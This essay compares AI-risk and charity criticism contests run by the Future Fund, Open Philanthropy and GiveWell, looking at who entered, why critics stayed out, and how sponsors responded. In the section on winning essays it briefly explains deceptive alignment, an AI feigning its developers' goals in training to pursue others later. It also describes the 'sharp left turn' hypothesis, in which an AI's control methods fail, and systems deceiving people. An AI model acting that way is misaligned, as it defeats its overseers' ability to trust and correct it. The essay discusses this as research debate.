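GiveWell reported that its entrants included health economists, members of the global health and effective altruism communities, and people from entirely unrelated fields. Some were students and others had years of work experience. GiveWell gave no figures for these groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether most entrants were newcomers or regular readers of its research.

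The question probably helped attract outsiders at least as much as the money did. A health economist already knows how to check a cost-effectiveness model and can do so without forming a view about the future of civilization. Noah Haber's winning entry, for example, recommended a standard technique in health economics, which is to run a model many times with different plausible inputs and see how much the result varies. GiveWell also told entrants they did not have to write in its style or understand every detail of its analyses.

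Even so, GiveWell found that several entrants had proposed changes close to what it was already doing, because a calculation was in a separate spreadsheet or a label was unclear. A funder's informal reasons for thinking that AGI is 20 years away are surely easier for outsiders to misread than a published spreadsheet.

The two contests differed in subject, payment and question, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. GiveWell's success with outsiders also doesn't show that those outsiders were skeptics. A health economist who corrects an estimate of malaria deaths usually accepts that donors should rank charities by cost-effectiveness. Someone who rejects that idea had little reason to enter, whatever GiveWell paid.

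### The distance between critic and sponsor

Among those who answered Beckstead, nostalgebraist gave the fullest account of why the most skeptical people would stay out. Experts who find the whole subject silly are likely to think poorly of the fund's reasoning in general. They also disagree with the fund about so many things that it is hard for them to know which one to write about.

Nostalgebraist claimed no expertise but described being in a similar position. To nostalgebraist, some of the reports the fund relied on seemed wrong in their basic method, so anyone who found them convincing must hold many other beliefs that nostalgebraist didn't share. That made it hard to know where to begin. A critic whose beliefs are further from the fund's has more work to do and a smaller chance of success, and nostalgebraist warned that this could bias the whole set of entries.

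Suppose an entry takes an insider 30 hours, and each additional disagreement with the sponsor adds 20 hours and halves the chance of winning. Because the two effects multiply, expected pay under Open Philanthropy's prizes falls from $56 an hour to about $17 with one additional disagreement, $6 with two and $2 with three. The critics who think the sponsor is most deeply mistaken have the least reason to enter, so the sponsor mostly hears from people who think it is slightly wrong.

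A critic's opinion of the sponsor also affects whether she enters. Suppose an expert values her time at $100 an hour and would need 200 hours to write a serious entry. To expect to break even on a $500,000 prize, she must put her chance of winning at 4% or more. If she thinks the judges reason badly about AI, her criticism is worth hearing for that reason, but she may also put her chance of winning well below 4%.

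Noah Scales said publicly that he would probably not compete because he considered the pursuit of AGI unethical, was uncomfortable with the fund's use of subjective probability, and knew little about the risks.

Even people close to the fund were unsure what to write, so distance isn't the only obstacle. Habryka reasoned that Beckstead had probably read the same arguments he had, so their different conclusions had to come from some other belief. He didn't know what that belief was.

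Zach Stein-Perlman agreed, although he thought there were decisive reasons to expect AGI sooner than the fund did and to consider it more dangerous. Another commenter asked why those reasons would not persuade the fund, whatever its cruxes were. Stein-Perlman answered that they might, but only with "a ton of work," because he would have to imagine every reason the fund might disagree and respond to each one.

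If a sponsor could hold its view for six plausible reasons, and each takes ten hours to answer, a critic faces 60 hours of work. If the sponsor says which two it relies on, the critic needs only 20. Publishing these cruxes therefore works like a larger prize, and it helps outsiders most because they have the longest list of possible reasons to consider.

Conversation would help for the same reason. Yonatan Cale, who thought AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, told the fund that changing its mind might require some back-and-forth. He then offered up to $100 of his own money to anyone who could bring his views closer to the fund's, and invited people to argue with him in the comments. At least two people did. They could ask Cale what he believed, while an entrant writing a 5,000-word essay for an anonymous panel could not ask the judges.

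### The reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned

Open Philanthropy had already used a method that doesn't require critics to risk working unpaid when it commissioned outside experts to review Tom Davidson's two reports. The experts did not have to beat other critics or change anyone's mind, and Open Philanthropy presumably paid them regardless of their conclusions.

An Open Philanthropy report gave a central estimate of about 8% for the chance that someone would develop AGI by 2036. Hájek and Strasser objected to the estimate's precision. Robin Hanson thought such a simple model might give a reasonable median date for AGI but would be least reliable about the earliest dates, which were the report's main subject. Joseph Halpern thought the estimate was as reasonable as any other single number, but he doubted that the report should aim for a single number.

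The other report considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Jones pointed out that living standards would then double about every two and a half years. He also argued that the slowest parts of an economy hold back the rest. Self-driving cars might replace drivers, for instance, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

Davidson argued that because annual growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones replied that this argument depended on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible.

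Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the starting point and said he was now less inclined to rely on it, though he still found the argument somewhat persuasive. He did not change his view on bottlenecks. He wrote that average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. If AI raised everyone to that level over 18 years, the economy would grow by about 30% a year without much new physical infrastructure.

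Jones could see from this exchange which argument Davidson had weakened and which he still defended, while a losing entrant in the Future Fund's contest would have learned neither.

The reviews also suggest how much the choice of critics can matter. According to nostalgebraist, five people reviewed the final version of the growth report. The two who found little to disagree with were Leopold Aschenbrenner, by then a Future Fund researcher, and Ege Erdil, a forecaster at the prediction site Metaculus. The other three were academic economists. Jones and Vollrath were strongly doubtful, while Paul Gaggl accepted that explosive growth was possible but doubted that it would last. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but a contest that attracted only people like Aschenbrenner and Erdil would have given Open Philanthropy much milder criticism.

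Nostalgebraist concluded that strong objections had changed little, since Holden Karnofsky had come out of the review process more confident. Potential entrants would therefore see themselves as the latest of many critics who had failed to persuade. Nostalgebraist wanted the fund to explain why the earlier reviews had not changed its views, so that new critics could better target their arguments.

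Davidson replied that the reviews were more favorable than nostalgebraist had implied. Halpern had called the AGI report the most serious attempt he had seen at such an estimate, and Jones had praised the growth report as balanced and clear. Davidson thought the reviews had been valuable even where nobody changed sides, because Open Philanthropy now understood why some experts disagreed and had less reason to worry that it was missing some major consideration.

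Davidson's reply is good evidence that Open Philanthropy read its critics carefully. But it would have done less to encourage potential contest entrants, who needed to know how often a critic had substantially changed the sponsor's estimate.

### Getting someone to read the entry

An outsider who decides to write still has to get the essay noticed. Suppose the Future Fund had an 80% chance of noticing an insider's essay, through the forum or people it trusted, and a 20% chance of noticing an outsider's. The outsider would then have a quarter of the insider's chance of winning, even if the judges were perfectly fair to every essay they read.

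The commenter Finngoeslong said that writing an entry was much less tempting when no one might read it, and suggested having an intern skim each entry for ten minutes. For 135 entries, that would take less than 23 hours. A thousand entries would take one person about a month, which seems modest for a contest with at least $195,000 in guaranteed prizes.

Forum votes could also reflect rivalry. Geoffrey Miller, who generally favored using them, noted that entrants would have a reason to downvote competing essays or withhold useful feedback. An entrant's friends would have a reason to praise the essay and attack its critics. A newcomer would face the same rivals with fewer friends on the forum to help.

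Leon Lang noted that people might prefer not to be publicly associated with the community. This could discourage some outsiders, because the fund would link to each entry from the forum unless it was too sensitive to publish.

Other commenters thought the fund should seek out its critics. Ardenlk recommended advertising in AI labs and universities, and outside the United States and Britain. Max Kearney suggested paying someone to identify people likely to have especially good arguments and approach them personally, perhaps over dinner. This would be close to commissioning a review, and the personal request would give experts who consider the subject silly a new reason to take part.

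Poor screening can't be the whole explanation, however, since Schukraft expected mostly like-minded entrants even though Open Philanthropy would read every entry.

### What a lack of winners would prove

Cale worried that if the Future Fund did not explain its beliefs, entrants would attack arguments it didn't hold. If nobody won, the fund might then decide that nobody had found a flaw even with $1.5 million on offer, and that this was strong evidence it was right.

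Whether that inference would be sound depends on how likely a good objection was to win. Suppose the fund starts out 50% confident that no decisive objection to its view exists, and that it would never pay for a bad argument. If a decisive objection does exist, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone who knows it will enter, a 50% chance that the fund will then read the essay, and a 50% chance that it will accept the argument. The objection then has only a 5% chance of winning, so a contest without a winner should raise the fund's confidence from 50% to about 51%.

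Now suppose the contest reaches critics better, raising these chances to 80%, 90% and 70%. A decisive objection would then win about half the time, and a lack of winners should raise the fund's confidence to about 67%. A sponsor can be reassured by a lack of winners only after making sure that its best critics were likely to enter and get a fair reading.

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that a failed contest might, depending on how it went, count against prizes as a way of producing useful knowledge. They did not say they would treat a lack of winners as proof that they were right. The conclusion about prizes would have been safer, but it would also have required knowing why people stayed out. A poor set of entries might mean that prizes don't work, or only that three months was too short.

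### Who won Open Philanthropy's prizes

Schukraft said in the discussion of the results that Open Philanthropy's winning entries were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were. It is harder to tell whether the winners were outsiders.

Several winners came from universities. Basil Halperin, who shared a first prize with Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, was a doctoral student in economics at MIT. Quintin Pope, who won the other first prize, was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. Zach Freitas-Groff was studying for a doctorate in economics at Stanford when he won a second prize. Michael Cohen, who won a third prize, had researched AI safety at Oxford and later revised his essay with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

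The other third prize went to Alex Bates, apparently the same person whose review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model had won an honorable mention a few months earlier. The background of David Wheaton, the other second-prize winner, is less clear.

Someone with a university post can still be an insider. Less than three hours after the Future Fund announced its prize, a commenter called zdgroff, apparently Freitas-Groff, was looking for collaborators on a project to estimate the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past cases. Freitas-Groff's winning essay used that method. Pope and Wheaton published versions of their essays on LessWrong, but this is weaker evidence that they were insiders, because Open Philanthropy had strongly encouraged entrants to post there or on the Effective Altruism Forum.

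The winners therefore seem to have been mostly skeptics who knew the sponsor's literature, and at least some were already part of the discussion. None is an obvious example of the kind of expert the Future Fund theorized about, who thinks the subject too silly to bother with. The work that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI came from outside the contest. Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 prize for it to the Forecasting Research Institute, a group for which it had recommended $6.3 million in grants the previous December.

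Much less is known about those who lost. Open Philanthropy did not publish a list of entrants or a breakdown of their backgrounds. Because it allowed multiple entries per person, even the number of entrants is unclear. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page collects essays that people posted publicly, including one that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. But entrants did not have to post their work, and those who did were probably more comfortable on the forum than those who didn't.

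A few unsuccessful entrants identified themselves in the discussion of the results. Miller asked for the judges' reactions to his essay on a possible moral backlash against AI. Ted Sanders, who had written about when AGI would arrive, was disappointed that five of the six winning essays seemed to be about risk. It isn't clear from either comment whether outsiders did worse than insiders, or whether an unfamiliar style kept anyone from winning a prize.

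People who never entered are even harder to count. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal to the essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow. When they won, he thought his rebuttal still held up. He said he had not thought to submit it and regretted that. His reason for not entering is public only because he happened to join the discussion afterward.

Open Philanthropy could have learned more by asking entrants what field they worked in, what their own probabilities were, and how they had heard of the contest, then publishing the totals. It could also have sent a short questionnaire to experts who had criticized its views but did not enter.

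## What sponsors said had changed afterwards

When Open Philanthropy announced its winners, Chris Leong wrote that the essays suggested the organization was now less worried about AI, and asked how much less. Schukraft replied that the organization had no single view on these questions and that other staff might have picked different winners. He also said he would not interpret the six essays as "collectively moving our views a ton," referring to the staff who had judged the contest.

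He added that the winners' greater skepticism about AI risk was unsurprising, since the contest sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. But an essay could also challenge a judge who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% by arguing for 35%. A commenter named Muireall recommended an essay by Marius Hobbhahn that criticized Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report and concluded that AGI would probably come sooner. None of the six winning titles suggests an argument that the risk is higher. Perhaps the judges found such essays weaker or already agreed with them.

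Schukraft wrote in the announcement that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others. In some cases they had liked an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft also wrote that researchers should not take the list as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

These caveats were candid, but they made the prizes hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful, which had only sharpened a disagreement, and which they had mostly rejected. He expected almost nobody to know what to do with the results, and the work of the entrants and judges to be wasted. Another commenter, ShayBenMoshe, asked whether any entry had informed a panelist in one of the ways the contest announcement listed. A third, Max H, asked whether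 the judges had found any rebuttal to a winning essay compelling. Schukraft answered none of these questions in that discussion.

Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to the prizes. He had read three or four of the winners quickly and thought one used a hopeless method and others offered very weak evidence. A commenter, zchuang, replied that this was a complaint about the community's habit of deferring, since Open Philanthropy had warned readers not to treat the list of winners as its settled opinion.

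### The essay about interest rates

"AGI and the EMH," an essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, shared first prize and drew the most criticism. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.

The argument depends on why people save. If investors expected AI to make everyone far richer within a few decades, they would have less reason to put money aside now. If they expected AI to kill everyone, they would also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract the savings that remained. In a simple textbook model,

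real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption

where the real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and impatience is the extra return people want for waiting a year. With impatience of 1% and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. A yearly risk of extinction works like additional impatience. Long-term rates were nowhere near such levels, so Halperin and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect either kind of AI in the next 30 years. A reader then has to accept that markets are badly wrong or that AGI is probably not close.

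Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that investors did not expect AGI. If they did, he wrote, AI companies' shares would be much more expensive relative to other shares, and analysts would at least sometimes mention AGI as the reason. He wondered whether the judges had previously believed otherwise. Mowshowitz stood by his earlier rebuttal and couldn't see what the judges had found in the essay beyond the fact that interest rates did not reflect the possibility of transformative AI. Geoffrey Miller agreed with him and added that investors hardly knew how to value cryptocurrencies, which were much less disruptive than superintelligence would be.

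Ted Sanders defended the essay as evidence, arguing that investors' lack of interest must count for something because they have a strong financial incentive to be right, even if the recent mispricing of computer-chip companies showed that they make mistakes. His own losing entry had applied the same reasoning to people who knew more about AI. With a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, a company's 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling it for ten years would be worth around $10 trillion. In October 2023, Sanders thought that AI companies' valuations, hiring and investment were far too low to match such expectations.

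Matthew Barnett gave the essay a more limited defense. He thought it valuable to test even a theory that seems obvious by working out its precise predictions, but he said the essay had changed his credences less than informal evidence had, such as how rarely investors talked in public about explosive growth. He also doubted that interest rates would rise as investors came to expect transformative AI. People might save more if they hoped to live longer or feared missing the chance to become extremely rich, which would push rates down. Linch found this objection more interesting than the others. Most critics said markets were wrong about AI, which was one of the two possibilities in the essay. If Barnett was right, interest rates might not be a guide to what markets expected.

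How much the essay should move a judge therefore depends on what she already believes about markets. Suppose she has a 20% credence in AGI by 2043, and thinks that if AGI is not coming by then, there is only a 2% chance that market prices would suggest it is. If she thinks investors would have a 10% chance of foreseeing AGI if it were coming, their failure to price it in should lower her credence to about 19%. If she thinks they would have a 60% chance, her credence should fall to about 9%, which would have crossed the Future Fund's threshold for a $500,000 prize. But if she had already taken into account that market prices did not reflect AGI, the essay should not change her credence.

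Such a judge could still learn something useful. She might never have thought of using interest rates to track investors' expectations, and might decide to watch them in the future. Open Philanthropy's rules allowed her to reward that, but readers can't tell from a $50,000 prize alone whether she learned something like this or halved her credence in AGI.

### Deception, evolution and a survey

David Wheaton's "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" states its conclusion as a probability. Deceptive alignment occurs when an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different ones later. A judge could fully accept Wheaton's figure and still might not change her estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe much.

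A judge might put the probability of catastrophe at 15%, with 10 of those points coming from scenarios involving deceptive alignment, which she thinks is 30% likely. If Wheaton's essay persuades her that deceptive alignment is 1% likely, those 10 points shrink to about a third of a point, and her total falls to a little over 5%. A colleague who starts with the same two estimates, but gets only 3 points from deceptive alignment, would fall to about 12%. The essay would have persuaded both judges equally about deceptive alignment, but the first would have changed her answer to the contest's question far more.

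The other first prize went to Quintin Pope's essay on the "sharp left turn," the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who fear this sometimes point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly after evolving slowly for a long time. Pope argued that the human leap depended on details of human evolution, such as the point at which people could pass substantial knowledge from one generation to the next. He saw no counterpart to those details in current or plausible future AI training, so he thought evolution was not evidence for a similar leap in AI.

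Max H objected that the real worry is about systems roughly as capable as a person, because they can reflect on their situation and deceive people. He argued that even a small, gradual improvement could be dangerous at that stage. Pope answered that the second half of his essay considered two ways AI might improve suddenly, both probably involving systems at or above human level, and argued that developers could manage them. Max H still thought Pope had attacked a weaker argument than the one his opponents made.

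A judge could agree with Pope about evolution and with Max H about the remaining danger. She would then stop relying on a bad argument for AI risk but be no less worried.

Alex Bates's "'Dissolving' AI Risk" used the geometric mean of the odds to combine survey answers about several steps on the way to a catastrophe. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three forecasters put a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 20%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have led with the ordinary average, which was 9.7% in this case. Jaime Sevilla replied that the geometric mean of odds has the better record in predicting complex events.

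Sevilla saw a more serious mistake in treating people's answers about different steps as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. If the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, the chance that both steps happen is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. But averaging the answers for each step first and then multiplying gives 50% times 50%, or 25%. This figure is too low because forecasters who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the other.

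The prize did not show whether the judges had accepted Bates's method, his conclusion, or only the idea that a single average hides a lot of disagreement. Critics therefore had little guidance about which arguments still needed a reply. Mowshowitz set up prediction markets on whether he would later think reviewing each winner had been worth his time. Guided by the markets, he wrote a response to Pope, then asked Open Philanthropy whether it found the response useful. He said he didn't expect to write about the other four essays unless the feedback was unexpectedly good.

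### What GiveWell reported

GiveWell reported its results in more detail. One of its researchers read all 49 entries, identified 100 separate suggestions, and recorded whether GiveWell planned more work on each and how urgent that work was. When it named the winners in December 2022, GiveWell expected the entries to shift some money between programs but not to change its list of recommended charities.

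GiveWell expected one of the two first-prize entries, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, to change its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water by very roughly 5% to 10%. This program, run by the charity Evidence Action, installs chlorine dispensers where people collect water. GiveWell did not yet know how the other first-prize entry, by Noah Haber on uncertainty, would affect any particular estimate.

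Romer and Romer Present wanted GiveWell to include a study that it had left out of its estimate of how many lives chlorination saves. GiveWell still thought it was right to exclude the study, because it implied an implausible effect that would have greatly changed the combined result. Romer and Romer Present also noticed that GiveWell was not reducing its estimates of future benefits as deaths from diarrhea declined. GiveWell agreed that it generally wanted to make this adjustment and hadn't. They also suspected an error in GiveWell's calculation of how its grants affected other funders' spending. GiveWell thought they were probably right, though the error made little difference.

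Some entries helped without being quite correct. Several criticized how GiveWell calculated deaths in its model for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. GiveWell thought none of them had identified the exact problem, but it already knew that this part of the model was poorly structured. It had written a corrected version months earlier but hadn't published it. GiveWell said that criticism of a known problem can help it decide what to fix first. Counting only changes in GiveWell's opinions would miss this benefit.

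### The deworming critique

The criticism with the largest effect that GiveWell could put in dollars came from outside the contest. It was *Deworming and decay*, a July 2022 critique by the Happier Lives Institute that had helped inspire the contest. GiveWell had assumed that children treated for parasitic worms would earn more as adults for 40 years, with no decline in the benefit. The institute found that the benefit shrank by about 12% a year in the main study GiveWell relied on. Allowing for this would cut the total economic benefit by 60%.

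GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for the work. It expected to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, a change it thought would have influenced between $2 million and $8 million in funding. The institute had assumed that the benefit started at the average of all the survey results and fell from there, but a benefit that falls over time must start above its average. In a note added to the critique in February 2023, Joel McGuire, one of its three authors, accepted GiveWell's higher starting point as reasonable, along with the smaller reduction that followed from it.

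Alex Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explained how GiveWell reached its final figure. The study surveyed people roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Because GiveWell doubted that deworming could raise incomes as much as the study found, Cohen counted only a fraction of each measured effect. He measured income on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.1 means a gain of about 10%.

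| Years after treatment | Effect measured in the study | Fraction counted | Effect GiveWell used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The measured effect fell by 72% between the first and last surveys, but the effect in GiveWell's model fell by only about 20%. This was because Cohen discounted the large early results more heavily, since they seemed less plausible. If the effect declined in this way, the lifetime benefit was worth 0.093, compared with 0.115 if it never declined. Cohen wasn't sure the decline was real, because the estimates were imprecise and the surveys had measured income in different ways. He therefore gave the two figures equal weight, which made the benefit 0.104, about 10% below the old estimate.

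McGuire welcomed the change as a clear improvement but pointed out that the result depended heavily on Cohen's judgment. If GiveWell had used the decline in the raw data and given no weight to the possibility that the benefit was constant, the reduction would have been about 49%. McGuire also noticed that Cohen had misclassified one of the ten studies used to judge whether such benefits usually fade. Cohen corrected the mistake and explained why it did not change his estimate.

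In most places, the revision was too small to affect a funding decision. One exception was a program in Lagos, Nigeria, whose estimated value fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times that of giving people cash. GiveWell's threshold for funding was then about 10 times.

### What GiveWell did about uncertainty

Haber's prize-winning entry dealt with the "optimizer's curse," which affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose a funder can support one of two programs. The first is worth 10 times as much as cash, and the funder knows this exactly. The second is worth 9 times as much, but the funder's estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 13. Half the time, the funder chooses the second program expecting 13 and gets 9. A funder who makes many such choices tends to favor programs it knows less about.

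Haber wanted GiveWell to run each model repeatedly and then rank the programs by a cautious result, such as the 20th percentile, which four-fifths of the results exceed. A year after the contest, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* rejected this proposal. GiveWell argued that it already reduced doubtful inputs before putting them into its models. For example, it counted only 13% of the measured effect of deworming on income. It said that ranking programs by a low percentile as well would penalize them twice for the same uncertainty and move the rankings further from what GiveWell believed.

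GiveWell did adopt part of the proposal. It said it would routinely give a low and a high value for the main inputs in its models, and would sometimes run simulations to find a range for the final result. In an example for mosquito nets in Uganda, the best estimate was 18 times the value of cash, with a low value of 7 and a high value of 27. GiveWell also found that it had trusted some data on mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide too much, and planned to correct this. But because it would still rank programs by its best estimates, it didn't expect the new approach to change its grants much.

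GiveWell admitted that it would probably never know whether Haber's method was better, because it can rarely observe the true values its models estimate. The material it published showed exactly which part of the advice it had rejected, but did not prove that the rejection was right.

### Iron fortification in India

Akash Kulgod won an honorable mention for *Cost effectiveness of iron fortification in India is lower*, which criticized GiveWell's support for adding iron to wheat flour. The program aims to reduce anemia, which doctors diagnose when a person's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls below a standard level. Kulgod argued that the international standard was too high for India.

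In GiveWell's October 2023 reply, *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification*, Andrew Martin calculated that under the lower standard Kulgod preferred, the share of Indians under 20 counted as anemic would fall from 44% to 25%, and the program's cost-effectiveness would fall by about 54%. Possible harms from extra iron might reduce cost-effectiveness by another 10%. Together, these changes would lower GiveWell's estimate from about 9 times the value of cash to about 4.

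GiveWell left its estimate unchanged after Martin's team read the research Kulgod had cited and consulted three experts on iron and anemia. One expert thought the study proposing the lower standard might have included people whose hemoglobin was low because of recent infections. Martin also noted that mild cases make up nearly half of all anemia in India but only about 5% of the disability it causes. If the new standard mainly reclassified mild cases as healthy, the program would lose little of its estimated benefit.

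In 2024 four researchers at GiveWell spent a week looking for weaknesses in GiveWell's iron grants. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* (2025) mentioned the earlier criticism about hemoglobin standards. GiveWell had not changed its answer, but it called the question complex and decided that it had paid too little attention to how much anemia there really is. By May 2026, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, it was supporting a trial in Bangladesh to find the hemoglobin levels at which people begin to have significant symptoms. Kulgod had raised a similar question, but GiveWell's summary of the episode does not connect the trial to his entry.

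GiveWell also reported that its $8.2 million grant in 2021 to Fortify Health, the charity that runs the flour program, had been about twice as cost-effective as expected. In *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, Tony Senanayake (2026) described the charity's lower costs and rapid growth, and said that GiveWell had also begun to count benefits that its earlier model left out, including fewer newborn deaths. This does not show that Kulgod was wrong, because a program can become cheaper and reach more people even if official figures overstate how many of them have anemia.

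### A larger problem that the winning entry missed

The winning entry on water shows that a careful critique of a model can miss the model's most important weakness. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million to Dispensers for Safe Water. The charity installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, according to GiveWell's *Lookback*. But new evidence suggested that fewer people in Kenya were using them than GiveWell and Evidence Action had thought. GiveWell originally estimated the program's cost-effectiveness at about 7 times its benchmark, and as of May 2025 at about 5 times, according to its *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*.

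That is a fall of nearly 30%, mainly because of the evidence on usage. GiveWell had expected the winning entry to lead to a change of 5% to 10%, and none of the six suggestions in its summary of that entry was about how many people used the dispensers. GiveWell later decided not to renew its support. Evidence Action announced in *Following the evidence even when it's hard* that it would end the program in Malawi and reduce it to 55% of its size in Uganda, after phasing out more than half of its dispensers in Kenya.

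Romer and Romer Present could hardly have discovered this from a spreadsheet, because someone had to visit households to check whether people were putting chlorine in their water. Readers who examine a published model for a contest will mostly find mistakes in the model, so a sponsor has to pay for other research to check whether the data going into it are true.

### Why outsiders can check one sponsor and not the other

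GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets and a record of how each revision changes its estimates. Anyone who doubted the 10% cut for deworming could open the calculation, replace Cohen's 50% weight with another number, and see the result. McGuire found a mistake in the evidence within hours of publication. Readers can also see where GiveWell rejected a criticism and judge its reasons.

They still have to trust GiveWell about some things. A spreadsheet can't prove that Cohen honestly thought the two readings of the deworming data were equally likely. But his choice is visible, so critics can argue about it and calculate how much it matters.

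Open Philanthropy's contest results included nothing similar. Schukraft's statement that the winners had not moved the judges "a ton" is consistent with an average change of half a percentage point or of five. Small changes might have been reasonable, but outsiders could not check their size or see which arguments had caused them.

Open Philanthropy could have published each judge's credences from before and after the contest, without names, and added a sentence on the most influential argument in each winning essay. That would have answered most of the questions from Leong, ShayBenMoshe and Mowshowitz. It could not have been as precise as GiveWell, because much of what its staff believed about AI was not in a spreadsheet.

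### Kevin Lacker's objection

GiveWell's detailed answers did not satisfy Kevin Lacker. In the comments on Arjmand's announcement of the winners, he wrote that he had hoped for deeper reflection, and gave two examples of more fundamental criticism. One was that poor countries have solved their health problems through economic growth and never through charity. The other was that charities working under a dictatorship help the dictator, who can spend less on public health when foreigners pay for it.

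A commenter named Jason replied that the contest had largely covered the second point, because GiveWell's models usually include an adjustment for public health spending that a charity displaces. In the example for mosquito nets in Uganda, GiveWell reduced the estimated benefit by 33% to allow for what other funders would otherwise have paid. Jason thought the argument about growth was already well known. He said a useful entry would have to identify a specific program that charities could afford and show that it was likely to increase growth, which he thought would take a much larger incentive than $20,000.

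Nick Laing, who worked in health care in Uganda, also doubted that anyone knew how to produce economic growth reliably. He was more sympathetic to the point about dictators and thought GiveWell should deduct at least a little for it. Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that many poor countries had greatly improved their health without much growth, and that China's largest health gains had come before its economy began growing quickly. He doubted that one charity's departure would threaten any dictator.

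Lacker was not sure a deduction would work, because the political effects of aid might be impossible to measure. He had been reading a book about the Democratic Republic of the Congo that he described as broadly opposed to aid organizations there, on the grounds that they propped up the regime. He thought supporters and opponents of such organizations mostly ignored each other.

Some writers did use the contest to question GiveWell's broader assumptions. The essays collected on EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page include criticisms of how GiveWell compares different kinds of benefit, and a call for it to assume that transformative AI will arrive sooner. But all of these could lead to a new number in the model, whereas Lacker was asking whether the model measured the right things.

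Much disagreement can remain after a sponsor accepts a correction. McGuire wrote that the revised deworming estimate improved GiveWell's analysis but hardly changed his own institute's view of deworming, which did not seem to improve people's reported well-being in the long run.

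## Adversarial collaborations and persuasion tournaments

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study and agree in advance how it will test their dispute. By contrast, when Cohen and McGuire argued about how to weigh the deworming surveys, both already knew what the surveys had found and could see how each choice would change the answer. Neither side in an adversarial collaboration has the powers of a contest sponsor, who asks the question, judges the answers and decides which ones to pay for.

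Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, named the method adversarial collaboration and suggested a procedure, based partly on what had gone wrong in their own attempt. They thought the method was new, but a few months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) explaining that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

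### A dispute about Linda

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

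The mistake persisted when they asked how many women like Linda fit each description and gave the two descriptions to different people. Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, suspected that the word "and" caused it. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include people who are only one or the other. Some participants might likewise have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, in which case a larger number would be correct.

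Hertwig tested this in Munich. On average, his participants estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists." When he changed the second phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement," the average estimate for that group fell to 125.

Kahneman granted that "and" could be ambiguous but didn't believe it had misled his participants. The two men looked for wording both would accept as a fair test, and Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are feminists," which is clumsy but hard to misread. He predicted that this phrase would eliminate the mistake, while Kahneman expected it to persist. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

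In the first experiment, each participant also estimated the size of one unrelated group, high school teachers. Each opponent could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated group. Kahneman added five unrelated groups and had participants rank all the groups by size before estimating them. The table gives the average estimates for 100 people like Linda.

| Description | First experiment | Hertwig's follow-up | Kahneman's follow-up |
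|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held in the first experiment and in his own follow-up, while Hertwig's held in the follow-up Hertwig had designed. If each had published only his own follow-up, the two papers would have appeared to refute each other. The joint paper showed that the result depended on whether people were comparing groups, which neither man had expected. Both had also expected "who are" to remove the mistake, but it did not in the first experiment.

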